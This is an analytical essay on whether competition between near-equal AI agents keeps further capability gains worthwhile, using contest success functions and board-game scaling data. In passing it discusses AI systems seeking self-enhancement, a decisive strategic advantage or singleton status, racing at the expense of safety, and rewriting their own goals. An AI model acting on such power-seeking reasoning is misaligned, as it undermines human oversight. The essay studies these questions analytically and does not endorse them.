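# Does rivalry between comparably capable AI systems keep greater intelligence worth having?

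## Why greater capability might stop paying, and what a rival changes

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to want many of the same means. An agent that wants to prove theorems and an agent that wants to sell shoes both do better with more money, more computing power and better reasoning. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the thesis since the late 2000s, and one standard prediction from it is that an advanced system would try to make itself more intelligent.

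How far an agent would go in improving its capability is less clear. "Capability", "intelligence" and "cognition" all refer here to how well a system turns information and computation into success at its aims. Intelligence is useful for what it helps an agent get, and for some goals a moderately intelligent agent already gets nearly everything there is. One argument is that a rival changes this, because when two systems of about equal strength want the same thing, even a small improvement shifts who gets it. Improvement would then stay worthwhile long after an agent working alone would have stopped.

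### A task with nothing left to improve

The marginal return on capability is how much one more unit of capability helps an agent achieve its goal. If V(c) is how well an agent of capability c achieves its goal, the marginal return is V(c + 1) − V(c). Saturation means that this difference is close to zero.

The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, is a clear example of saturation. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern reports exact solutions for maps of up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, found by 2007, that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. A planner a thousand times more capable could not shorten the exact solutions, and could shorten the world tour by less than a twentieth of one percent. But saturation is always relative to a goal, and if the goal includes speed,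 there is still room for improvement, since the more capable planner might well find the route sooner.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions a formal result with the same structure. Decision theorists value information as the expected result of the best decisions made with it, minus that of the best decisions made without it. Information that never changes a decision is therefore worth zero, and so is extra thinking that ends in the same route.

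Even when more capability adds almost nothing, an agent will stop pursuing it only if the pursuit requires giving up something else it values. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep recounting them. Each count adds less confidence than the last, but the agent will continue if it has nothing better to do.

### The argument from a rival

A business could use the route planner to cut its costs. Gwern's example is a shipping company whose profit margin is a few percent of revenue. If it could remove the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning, it would have a major advantage over its competitors. A monopolist would save the same money, but a carrier with a competitor could also use the saving to underbid and win the whole contract, even if its costs were only 1% lower.

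Stated generally, the argument has four premises:

1. Both agents want the same prize, and what one gets the other goes without.
2. The two are near parity, the state in which rivals are equally capable, so that each has an even chance if there are no draws.
3. The outcome depends on relative capability: on which agent is better, however good or bad both may be.
4. The improvement costs less than it wins.

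If all four hold, each agent has a reason to improve, no matter how capable the two already are.

The fourth premise is a simple inequality. Let W be the value of the prize, Δp the rise in the chance of winning that the improvement brings, and k its cost. The improvement pays when Δp × W > k. With a prize worth 1,000 and an improvement that moves the odds from 50% to 52%, an agent should pay anything up to 20. The absolute level of capability appears nowhere on the left-hand side, and this is what separates the contest from the fixed task, where V(c + 1) − V(c) shrinks as c grows. (How large Δp is for a given gain depends on the kind of contest.)

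Δp × W is a private return, the amount an improvement is worth to the agent who makes it if the rival does not improve. If the rival makes the same improvement, the odds go back to 50% and both agents are worse off by k. So the argument can explain why two agents would keep improving, but it doesn't show that greater intelligence leaves either of them better off.

The premises can also fail, and the third seems the most likely to. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game, so more intelligence would help neither, even though they are rivals. A competent defender may be able to stop every attack. The threat of ruinous retaliation can make victory useless. The first premise fails if the two rivals can strike a bargain that leaves both better off than a fight would.

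Premise 4 is weaker than it should be. An agent with limited resources needs intelligence to be a better use of them than the alternatives, which is a stricter test than whether intelligence is worth the resources it takes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, calls this the "resource balance principle": a rational system shifts resources among its parts until a little more would add the same benefit in each. A rival raises the return on many things at once, including hardware and money. It may also raise the return on changing the agent's own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an artificial general intelligence might have reason to rewrite its utility function (the ranking of outcomes it acts on) so that it can bargain, threaten and resist blackmail better. Against some opponents, being impossible to blackmail could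 be worth more than being more intelligent.

### What Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky claim

Pieces of the argument are scattered through the early literature on AI motivation, and they do not all point the same way.

Bostrom expects most intelligent agents to want cognitive enhancement, but he spends most of his discussion on exceptions. His main example is an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, so that it will accept a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. If the agent expects to meet no "savvy bookies", or refuses to bet, it loses little by leaving its beliefs inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing them. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little need for intelligence of its own. Bostrom's extreme case is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and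 digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom contrasts these with one special situation. If an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, it would place a very high value on enhancement. This value comes from rivalry, but part of the prize is having no more rivals. Bostrom hints at what happens afterwards in a footnote on the "singleton", his term for an agent with no significant opposition. He notes that some present reasons for developing technology, such as those that arise from unwanted arms races, would not apply to a singleton. The footnote is about technology, so applying it to intelligence extends his point, though in a natural way.

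Bostrom's passage on resources counts against the argument. He thinks a singleton would go on acquiring resources almost without limit because they become so easy to get, and that it could use the surplus to compute better plans and build stronger defences. But agents competing with others "of similar powers" may find that acquisition isn't worthwhile, for example because the others have already taken everything within reach. He says such strategic considerations are not yet fully understood. So near-equal rivals can reduce the benefit of an investment as well as increase it, depending on whether there is still something to compete for.

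Competition between agents plays a fairly small part in Omohundro's work. Omohundro (2008), the paper that introduced the "basic AI drives", describes an arms race between a self-improving system and the constraints people place on it. Rival agents appear in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper. There he argues that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's irrationalities and take money from it, and that this pressure makes agents more rational in markets and in evolution. But he adds that a self-improving AI would not wait for this pressure. Markets and natural selection correct only the faults that competitors currently exploit, whereas a system inspecting its own design would consider every possible vulnerability and remove it if doing so did not take too many resources.

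Omohundro and Bostrom differ here, at least in emphasis. Omohundro treats a merely possible exploiter as reason enough to fix a fault, while Bostrom thinks it depends on whether the agent expects to meet one. The disagreement comes down to how likely such a meeting is and how much effort the repair takes. Omohundro has grounds for thinking the effort is small, since a system has to discover an efficiency gain only once and then benefits from it for the rest of its life. If that is right, an agent could keep improving for a long time with no rival in prospect, and rivalry would be less necessary to explain continued improvement than it seems.

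The abstract of another of his talks, *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), describes a very wasteful form of rivalry, in which each entity makes its own structure so complex that competitors must use resources to sense it, represent it and compete with it. He calls the result "Mutually Assured Distraction". Demand for cognition would be enormous but nobody would benefit, which he regards as an incentive for peaceful coexistence. He adds that posing a hard problem is probably much easier than solving one, so some weaker entities could survive alongside stronger ones. This weakens premise 3, because the more capable system would not necessarily win.

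In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much a mind gains by working to improve minds, and draws much of his evidence from human evolution. In his example of saturation, if our ancestors could already outwit the average deer and extra brain did not help them do it better, a more efficient brain would have evolved to be smaller. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Perhaps the opponents who mattered were other humans. Yudkowsky says that competition between humans, unlike competition between scorpions, is likely to depend on brains rather than armour plating.

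Yudkowsky accepts the mechanism behind the argument from rivalry but treats it as a possible distortion in his data. If everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly the smartest, small cognitive advantages bring outsize rewards, and the growth of the brain is weaker evidence of what intelligence can do elsewhere. A machine working on protein folding, in his example, gets no outsize reward for being only slightly better. He doubts the distortion was large enough to hide diminishing returns. Still, a high return on beating a rival is no evidence of a high return on anything else.

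### Diminishing returns and small edges

The best-known worry about more computing power is that each increase brings less benefit than the last. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, made this case in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that computing power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but people were not ten billion times happier or healthier.

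His example from AI is chess. Players' strength is measured in Elo ratings, where a given difference in points always predicts the same expected score. A player 100 points ahead should score 64%. Over more than 30 years, the ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. Felten argues that if designing better machines is like this, intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T it would have reached a level of about T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth and far too slow to be an explosion.

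Gwern answers similar arguments by Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold partly by saying that small advantages on a task can have large consequences, "particularly in competitive settings". For example, a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can end up with a billionaire's fortune. The essay closes with a parable in which two roundworms debate whether a much cleverer worm would be any use, given how quickly mazes become hard. One says that a worm twice as fast through the maze might get all the rotting food at the end, rather than twice as much.

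The essay's worked example is less apt than the worms because its two players are 476 rating points apart, which is nowhere near parity. It pits Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of about 2882, against the chess engine Komodo, rated 3358. The engine has an expected score of 94% per game and about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. (This calculation treats expected score as the chance of winning, which ignores draws.) The effect survives at smaller gaps, though more modestly. By the same method, Felten's 100-point lead raises the chance of winning from 64% in a single game to about 75% in a five-game match.

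Felten and Gwern can both be right, because Felten is measuring what more computing power does for the world, or for the next machine, while Gwern is measuring what it does for whoever has it. Felten's chart also fits the argument from rivalry fairly well, since a 100-point lead predicts the same 64% expected score whether the players are beginners or engines. But the chart could undermine premise 4. If each doubling of computation adds the same number of points, each one requires twice as much additional computation as the one before, and the eleventh requires 1,024 times as much as the first. Unless the prize grows too, or computation gets cheaper, another doubling will eventually cost more than it is worth, even against an evenly matched rival.

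### Are near-equal rivals realistic?

Premise 2 holds only while no system gets far ahead of the rest. Short leads also limit how much an owner gains from having the most capable system, because a lead of a few weeks is worth only what the owner can win or lock in during those weeks.

Whether leads stay short depends on how AI systems improve, and Yudkowsky's paper describes two extremes. In one, AI projects sell and copy each other's improvements, and nobody can solve 90% of an important problem before somebody else has solved 88% of it. In the other, a leading AI uses its gains to improve itself further, so quickly that a seven-day lead becomes unbridgeable. He leaned towards the second. The outcome depends on the speed of this feedback and on whether improvements spread to rivals. China could grow at 8% a year while Australia grew at 3% because China could import knowledge that others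 had already produced. Chimpanzees never caught up with our ancestors because the useful genes did not spread to them. A close race in the early years would not show which scenario is correct, because in the second the leader pulls away late.

The argument therefore holds only if improvements are large enough to change who wins, but not so large that the first one ends the rivalry.

The argument concerns AI agents with aims of their own, deciding whether more capability would serve those aims. A close race between AI companies would be a different kind of rivalry, because companies decide on training runs based partly on revenue, investors and regulators. In *Self-improvement races*, Oesterheld (2016) discusses rivalry among AIs themselves, in which several compete for dominance and may sacrifice safety for speed, and argues that the goals of AIs could diverge further than those of human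 factions do.

Even if AI companies are at parity, the agents their customers use may not be evenly matched. Two customers on opposite sides of a negotiation may both use copies of the same model, so their agents start out equal. If one customer then pays for a hundred times as much computation, the agents may no longer be close to equal, even though the companies' ranking has not changed.

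## How a small gain in capability changes the chance of winning

A hundredfold advantage in computation could decide a negotiation or hardly affect it, depending on how the result is related to each side's inputs. Economists describe this relationship with a contest success function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning, or its share of the prize, based on both sides' inputs. The formula can be used to calculate Δp, the change in the chance of winning, in the test of whether an improvement is worthwhile.

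Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compared the two main families. His inputs were resources such as troops or lobbying money, so applying the formulas to capability is a mild extension. To match his notation, k now stands for a property of the contest instead of the cost of an improvement, and V replaces W as the value of the prize.

### Ratios and differences

In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock had used to study lobbying, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two inputs raised to a power m:

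p / (1 − p) = (C1 / C2)^m, which gives p = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. A side with twice its rival's input has odds of 2 to 1 when m = 1 and 8 to 1 when m = 3. As m approaches zero, each side's chance of winning approaches one half, and as m grows without limit, the side with the larger input always wins.

In the difference form, only the gap between the inputs counts:

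p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

Here k measures how strongly a lead affects the chance of winning. With k = 0.04, a lead of ten units gives a 59.9% chance of winning, whether the scores are 110 to 100 or 1,010 to 1,000.

Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya state in *Contest Functions* that multiplying both inputs by the same number does not change the chance of winning in the ratio form, and that adding the same number to both does not change it in the difference form. They also note that taking logarithms turns one form into the other. The log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are k(C1 − C2) in the difference form and m(ln C1 − ln C2) in the ratio form.

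When the log-odds of winning rise by a small amount, the chance of winning, p, rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. In the difference form, one more unit of input adds k to the log-odds, so the slope is k·p(1 − p). In the ratio form, a small proportional gain in input adds m times that proportion to the log-odds, so the slope is m·p(1 − p) per proportional gain. At parity, where p = 1/2, a 1% improvement raises the chance of winning by about m/4 of a percentage point.

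The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the sides are even, 0.09 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 0.01 at 99%. Both curves are therefore steepest at parity, which is the part of the argument from rivalry that the mathematics fully supports.

If gains in the ratio form are measured in units rather than percentages, the slope is m·p(1 − p) / C1, and the division by C1 moves the steepest point. Hirshleifer shows that for m above 1 this point is at p = (m − 1) / 2m, which is always below one half. With m = 3, an extra unit helps a side most when it has 79% of its rival's input and a one-in-three chance of winning. With m at 1 or below, each extra unit adds less to the chance of winning than the one before.

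Hirshleifer thought this counted against the ratio form, at least for war, where he expected an enormous gain from moving from just below the enemy's strength to just above it. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) proves that no smooth contest function that treats both sides alike and depends only on the ratio can switch from increasing to diminishing returns exactly at parity. Intuitively, the return on a 1% gain peaks at parity, but each further unit is a smaller percentage of a growing input, so the return per unit is already falling when the two sides are equal.

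### Ten more units at two levels of capability

The third premise of the argument from rivalry was that the outcome depends on relative capability. "Relative" can mean a ratio or a difference, and the two give very different answers about saturation. Suppose two sides are exactly level and one of them improves. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to the following:

| Contest | Both start at | 10 more units | 10% more |
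|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 100 | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Ratio form, m = 1 | 1,000 | 50.25% | 52.4% |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 100 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| Difference form, k = 0.04 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 98.2% |

The rivals are equally capable in every row. Yet in the ratio form, a ten-unit gain raises the chance of winning about a tenth as much when both start at 1,000 as when both start at 100, and at 100,000 it would hardly raise it at all. Parity therefore prevents saturation only if the contest has the difference form in units that the agent can keep adding with the same resources per unit, or if the agent can keep making the same percentage gains with no more resources than before.

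Jia and colleagues describe a model by Baye and Hoppe in which firms compete for a patent. Each firm pays for a number of independent trials, each trial produces an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins. Every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials, which is the ratio form with m = 1. A firm with 110 trials against a rival's 100 therefore wins with probability 110/210, or 52.4%.

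Now suppose a trial's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n trials then has an average quality of n / (n + 1). For a firm working alone with 100 trials, ten more raise this average from 0.9901 to 0.9910. With 1,000 trials, ten more raise it from 0.99900 to 0.99901, a gain about 90 times smaller. The gain in the chance of beating an equal rival shrinks only about tenfold, from 2.4 percentage points to 0.25. A firm that doubles its trials from 1,000 to 2,000 improves its best design by only 0.0005 on average, but it beats a rival that still has 1,000 two times out of three.

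So in this contest, rivalry greatly slows saturation but doesn't stop it. An agent has as much reason to double its capability at 1,000 as at 100 if doubling is equally easy at both levels, but if it can only add ten units at a time, further additions will eventually become pointless.

Some contests have neither form. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, studies rules that give each contestant some chance regardless of effort. In his simplest example, three contestants have inputs of 2, 1 and 0, and each gets a headstart of 1. The leader's chance of winning is 1/2. If all three double their inputs, it rises to 5/9 because the headstarts matter less. If two equal rivals each have a headstart of 100, a 10% gain in one side's input raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51.2% when both inputs start at 100, and to 52.2% when both start at 1,000. In a contest with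 a fixed element of luck, proportional gains can therefore become more valuable as capability rises.

### Which form do real contests have?

Hirshleifer thought the right form depends on the conditions of the fight. He expected the ratio form in idealised conditions, with an open battlefield, full information and weapons that never weaken. He expected the difference form when the losing side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted, because even a side that commits nothing to the fight then keeps something.

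There isn't much data to settle the matter. Hwang found no consensus on which form is more plausible, and built a formula that contains both as limiting cases and estimated it on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Jia and colleagues explain why such estimates are hard. Researchers usually can't observe effort, so they use proxies such as troop numbers, which leave out morale and intelligence. Contestants also adjust their effort to the score. Batchelder concluded in a 1983 survey that it would take an unrealistic amount of data to tell apart two common versions of the difference form, one that assumes bell-curve noise and one that assumes the logistic curve used here.

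The answer also depends partly on the units used to measure capability. Because a logarithm turns ratios into differences, the same contest can have the ratio form in computation and the difference form in a measure of skill that rises with the logarithm of computation. Changing the unit doesn't change the contest or the computation needed to win it. If each additional point of skill takes more computation than the last, the constant 59.9% in the table is correct, but achieving it takes more and more computation. Felten's chess chart raised this problem for premise 4. Anyone making a claim about marginal returns therefore needs to specify the increment and what it takes to achieve it.

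### Elo ratings and a yardstick for decisiveness

Games between programs avoid most of the measurement problem, since an experimenter can set each side's computation and run thousands of games. What they need is a scale, and the Elo rating provides one. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the usual curve behind it:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's lead in rating points. This is the difference form with k = (ln 10)/400, or about 0.00576 per point.

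The Elo formula is also the ratio form with m = 1. If we define a player's strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, then a 400-point lead means ten times the strength, and a player's expected score is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. An Elo rating is therefore a logarithmic measure of strength, as decibels are of a sound's power.

A gain of 50 points multiplies any player's odds by 1.33. For a player level with the opponent, it raises the expected score from 50% to 57.1%. For a player already 400 points ahead, the same gain raises the expected score only from 90.9% to 93.0%, because there is less room left to improve.

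Ratings also give a way to find m. Let D be the doubling gain, the number of Elo points a player gains from twice the computation or thinking time. Doubling multiplies the player's odds by 10^(D/400). In a ratio-form contest whose input is computation, doubling multiplies the odds by 2^m. Setting the two equal gives

m = D / (400 × log10 2) = D / 120.4

Combining the two formulas gives the following scores, which are this report's own calculations and not a published result. If doubling the computation adds 60 points, m is about 0.5 and the player with twice the computation should score 58.5%. If it adds 120 points, m is about 1 and the score is 66.6%. If it adds 240 points, m is about 2 and the score is 79.9%. The next two sections give measured values for game programs.

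The measure m is a single number only if every doubling of computation adds the same number of rating points. If the gain per doubling shrinks as computation grows, m shrinks too, and the benefit of more computation levels off faster than the ratio form alone would suggest. In games with draws, the expected score counts a draw as half a win, so m describes the share of game points rather than the chance of victory. It also covers only gains from computation, while a better algorithm might add 100 rating points with no extra computation.

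### From a steep curve to a reason to spend

Even where the curve is steepest, the gain from an extra unit of input can be too small to justify spending anything. In Hirshleifer's first numerical example, two sides compete for a prize worth V = 100 in a difference-form contest with k = 0.04, and each unit of input costs 1. The curve is steepest at parity, where its slope is k/4 = 0.01, so one more unit raises expected winnings by 0.01 × 100 = 1, exactly what it costs. Neither side gains by committing anything, so both stay at zero, and each has an even chance of winning and expected winnings of 50.

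Ewerhart, who later solved the model completely, found that this peace is the outcome whenever neither side values the prize at more than 4/k, which is 100 here. Even without an agreement, neither side fights, because the resources it would use are worth more than what it could expect to gain. (The section on bargaining agents covers negotiated peace.) Premise 4 can therefore fail, and the argument from rivalry with it, between equal rivals who want the same prize, which is where the argument should be strongest. Since the slope at parity doesn't depend on the level of capability, two sides at 1,000 each would have no more reason to add to their inputs than two sides at zero.

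The ratio form never allows such a peace. If both sides commit nothing, the smallest positive input takes the whole prize, so somebody always has a reason to start. What happens next depends on m. A side gains m·p(1 − p)·V / C from one more unit. At parity this is mV / 4C, and it equals the unit's cost of 1 when

C = mV/4

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each side spends 25, so together they use up half the prize. Each side ends with an expected net gain of 25, instead of the 50 it would have had in peace.

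*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994), which writes R for m, shows that this result holds for two identical sides choosing at the same time, as long as m is no more than 2. At m = 2, the two sides' combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above 2, each side would expect a loss if both spent the amount the formula gives, so either would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spends nothing, the other can cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first would then gain by spending again. No fixed level of spending is stable, so in equilibrium the sides choose their spending at random.

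Baye and colleagues proved that average total spending never exceeds the value of the prize, and that it equals the prize when the sides can choose any amount. They compared this result with laboratory contests that Millner and Pratt had run in 1989 for a prize of 8 dollars. With m = 1, players spent an average of 2.24 dollars each, against a prediction of 2. With m = 3, the uncorrected formula predicted 6 dollars each, or 150% of the prize in total, but players spent 3.34 dollars each, or 84% in total.

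Because mV/4 is finite, a rival gives an agent a reason to spend only up to a certain point. If a unit of capability costs c rather than 1, that point is mV/(4c) units. If cheaper computation halves c, both sides buy twice as much capability, spend the same amount of money, and each still has a 50% chance of winning. In the ratio form, rivalry can keep capability growing as long as capability keeps getting cheaper or the prize keeps growing, but growth stops if both the price and the prize are fixed.

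### When both sides improve

In an example using the ratio form with m = 1, two sides with inputs of 100 each compete for a prize of 1,000, and raising an input by ten units costs 20. A side that improves alone raises its chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, which is worth 23.8, for a net gain of 3.8. If its rival has already improved, its chance is 47.6% unless it improves too, and catching up is again worth 23.8. Each side is therefore better off improving, whatever the other does. But if both improve, their inputs are 110 each, their chances return to 50%, and each side is 20 poorer.

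The private return is positive but the joint return is negative, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. The dilemma ends here once both sides reach a high enough level. At 1,000 units each, ten more would be worth only 2.5, so neither side would pay 20 for them, and both would be better off for having stopped. In the difference form with k = 0.04, ten more units are worth 98.7 at any level, so both sides would keep paying.

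These calculations assume that each side treats the other's choice as fixed and that the prize stays the same size. In the patent model above, more trials produce a better winning design, so the extra effort benefits society or the winner. But the value of the best design rises more and more slowly as the total number of trials grows, just as it would for a firm working alone.

When both sides improve equally, they can lose more than the resources they put into improving. In the peaceful example, both sides value the prize at 100. If one of them becomes four times as effective per unit committed, then in Ewerhart's treatment of the model the contest changes as if that side valued the prize four times as much. This gives Hirshleifer's second example, in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side with the higher value commits 65.8 units and wins with a probability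 of 93.3%. The other side commits nothing and has a 6.7% chance of winning. Hirshleifer calls this submission.

Converted back to equal stakes of 100, the more effective side spends about 16.5 and expects a net 76.8, up from 50 under peace. The other side's expected net falls from 50 to 6.7. Each side therefore has a strong private incentive to be the one that improves. But if both become four times as effective, both are above the 4/k threshold and peace no longer holds. Ewerhart calls the result war: each side varies its effort at random, sometimes making none. Each still wins half the time on average, as it did under peace, but both now spend effort that they didn't spend before.

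### When one side pulls ahead

When the two sides are no longer equal, p(1 − p) falls by the same factor for both. The leader has little left to gain, and the laggard's small improvements rarely change the result. A laggard 400 Elo points behind that gains 50 points raises its expected score from 9.1% to 11.8%, or 2.7 percentage points. The same gain between equals raises it by 7.1 percentage points.

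A gap in effectiveness can greatly reduce what both sides spend. In the ratio form with m = 1, if both value the prize equally but one is more effective per unit, the earlier derivation gives each side's best spending as V·p(1 − p), where V is the prize and p is one side's chance of winning. For a prize of 100, each side spends 25 at parity, 8.3 if the odds are 10 to 1, and about 1 if they are 100 to 1. Jia and colleagues report a similar pattern when the stakes are unequal, with the side that has less to win making less effort and its opponent then able to make less too.

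Basketball teams may also try less when the outcome is nearly settled. When Jia tested contest functions on National Basketball Association games, he left out games after 31 March, because teams that had secured first place in their division, or had no hope of the playoffs, might no longer be trying. He also left out games in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches often rest their best players at that stage. He excluded these games to avoid distorting his data, and did not measure how far effort falls.

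In the ratio form, an extra unit of input raises the laggard's chance of winning more than the leader's, because it is a larger proportion of the laggard's smaller input. With m = 1 and inputs of 400 and 100, ten more units raise the leader's chance from 80% to 80.4% and the laggard's from 20% to 21.6%. If a unit costs both sides the same, the laggard therefore has at least a slightly stronger incentive to add one.

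In the difference form, an extra unit of capability adds the same amount to either side's chance of winning at any given moment, but each further unit helps the weaker side more than the last until it draws level. A small improvement may therefore be useless to the weaker side while a large one is worthwhile. Ewerhart finds such outcomes and calls them insurgency: the stronger side holds a steady level of effort, while the weaker side alternates unpredictably between doing nothing and committing enough to overtake. Someone who looked only at the marginal return would wrongly conclude that the weaker side had given up for good.

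How decisive each round is also affects whether the side that is behind keeps trying. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* models a series of battles in which each win moves a side closer to final victory. With Tullock's ratio form, both sides keep exerting effort until the last battle, and the one behind sometimes wins a round and may regain the lead. This contrasts sharply with the version in which the greater effort always wins. High decisiveness gives equal rivals the strongest reason to look for a small edge, but it may also end the rivalry sooner once one of them finds it.

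## Hex and Go programs: contests that always have a winner

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect its own two opposite sides. A full board always contains a winning connection for exactly one player, so no game can end in a draw. The players also have equivalent goals, and an experimenter can set how much computation each one gets. These features make computer Hex the most favorable test of the argument that rivalry keeps greater intelligence worth having.

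### What more computation buys in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using widely varying amounts of computation. He used AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for teaching a neural network a board game by having it play against itself. During a game, the network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

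Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points (510 in the fit, and about 600 by a second evaluation method). In Jones's summary, an agent with twice its opponent's computation wins about two thirds of the time.

A gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in computation is about 150 per doubling, so the decisiveness m is 1.25. At that value, the agent with twice the computation should win 70% of games, and at 600 points per tenfold it should win 74%. The two-thirds figure is therefore slightly low for Jones's data. Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* that it is exact when m = 1.

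How much an agent gains from more computation depends on how much its rival has. Suppose two Hex agents start level, and one doubles its computation five times while the other adds none. With m = 1.25, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 70%, 85%, 93%, 97% and finally 98.7%. The fifth doubling adds less than two percentage points, which is close to saturation. But if the opponent has matched the first four doublings, the fifth raises the chance of winning from 50% to 70%, just as the first did.

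*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between win rates and strength. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so against a fixed opponent even a player whose computation grows slowly eventually does about as well as the leader. Strength, the quantity whose ratio between two players gives the odds, has no such limit and may be able to keep rising in a game without draws. The paper also discusses prizes that go entirely to the best system, such as a government contract. A tiny lead can then be worth the whole prize, but if luck affects performance, the expected reward again depends on the win rate.

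### The toy model

Jones suggests a simple model of why doubling computation has this effect. Each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the player with the highest number wins. This is the patent race from the previous section with random numbers instead of ideas. Each player's chance of winning is therefore its share of all the numbers drawn, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

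Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that if attempts at a task are independent and their scores come from the same continuous distribution, the best of n attempts is 400 × log10(n/m) Elo points ahead of the best of m attempts. Ten times as many attempts are therefore worth 400 points. This is true whether high scores are common or extremely rare, because only the order of the scores decides who wins.

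Hex agents gained about 500 points for the same increase, so extra computation helped them somewhat more than extra draws would. A Hex agent with twice its opponent's computation has 2.4 to 1 odds of winning, while a player in the toy model would need 2.4 times as many draws as its opponent to get the same odds.

A game based on the knapsack problem fits the toy model's formula almost exactly. In the ordinary problem, one agent chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, so the task is fixed and has a best answer. In *Investment vs. reward in a competitive knapsack problem*, Neumann and Gros (2021) turned it into a contest in which two neural networks take turns choosing from the same 16 items, and the one with the more valuable collection wins. A network with N_A neurons beat one with N_B neurons with probability N_A / (N_A + N_B). Neumann and Gros call this diminishing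 returns, because larger networks must add more neurons to get the same odds.

### Where the gains stop

In Hex, the gains from greater intelligence stop at perfect play. The player who moves first can always win with the best moves, so when two perfect agents take turns going first, each wins the half of the games it starts, and more computation can't change that. The gains can therefore saturate even between equal rivals in a game that never ends in a draw.

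Jones found that the computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board became one cell wider. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 multiplies it by 7^6, or about 118,000. If the pattern continued, an 11×11 board would need another 49 times as much. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so if two rivals doubled their computation every year, a board one cell wider would delay perfect play by less than three years. A larger problem therefore delays the point at which more computation stops helping, but the rivals still reach it.

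Neumann and Gros found the same ceiling in Connect Four, which a computer solver can play perfectly. Their agents' ratings rose steadily with the size of the neural network until they came within about ten Elo points of the solver and then levelled off.

Gains can also stop well before perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers and on Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse, so an agent that enlarged its network to beat a rival could have become weaker. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings earned higher ratings. In both games the board empties as players capture pieces, so the same simple endings recur often in the training data. The larger Oware networks became better at these endings but forgot what they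 had learned about openings, which matter much more. This is probably because the values of early positions keep changing during training while those of the endings stay almost fixed.

### How much m varies

Estimates of m differ a good deal between games, and also between measures of the input:

| Contest | Input that doubles | m | Expected score with twice the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training computation | 1.25–1.5 | 70–74% |
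| Toy model | Random draws | 1 | 67% |
| Knapsack contest | Neurons | 1 | 67% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Network parameters | about 0.88 | 65% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 59% |

In Pentago, players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Pentago and Connect Four can both end in draws, so their figures describe shares of the points. Neumann and Gros don't know why their exponent for computation is less than half of Jones's. They suggest that the games may differ in kind, or that the gap may arise because Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider, while they only made theirs wider.

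The gap is large enough to affect an agent's decisions. Giving one of two equal rivals 10% more computation raises its expected score by about 3 percentage points in Hex but only 1.3 in Connect Four. By the formula in the previous section, two equal rivals would each spend up to 31% of the prize's value in a contest as decisive as Hex, and up to 14% in one like Connect Four.

Computation spent during a game also helps. Jones found that an agent trained with less computation can perform equally well if it searches more during play. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small AlphaZero-style chess network scored 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. If playing without search counts as one search, the gain averages about 320 points per tenfold increase in searches, or m = 0.8, though the gain from each tenfold increase could shrink as searches are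 added.

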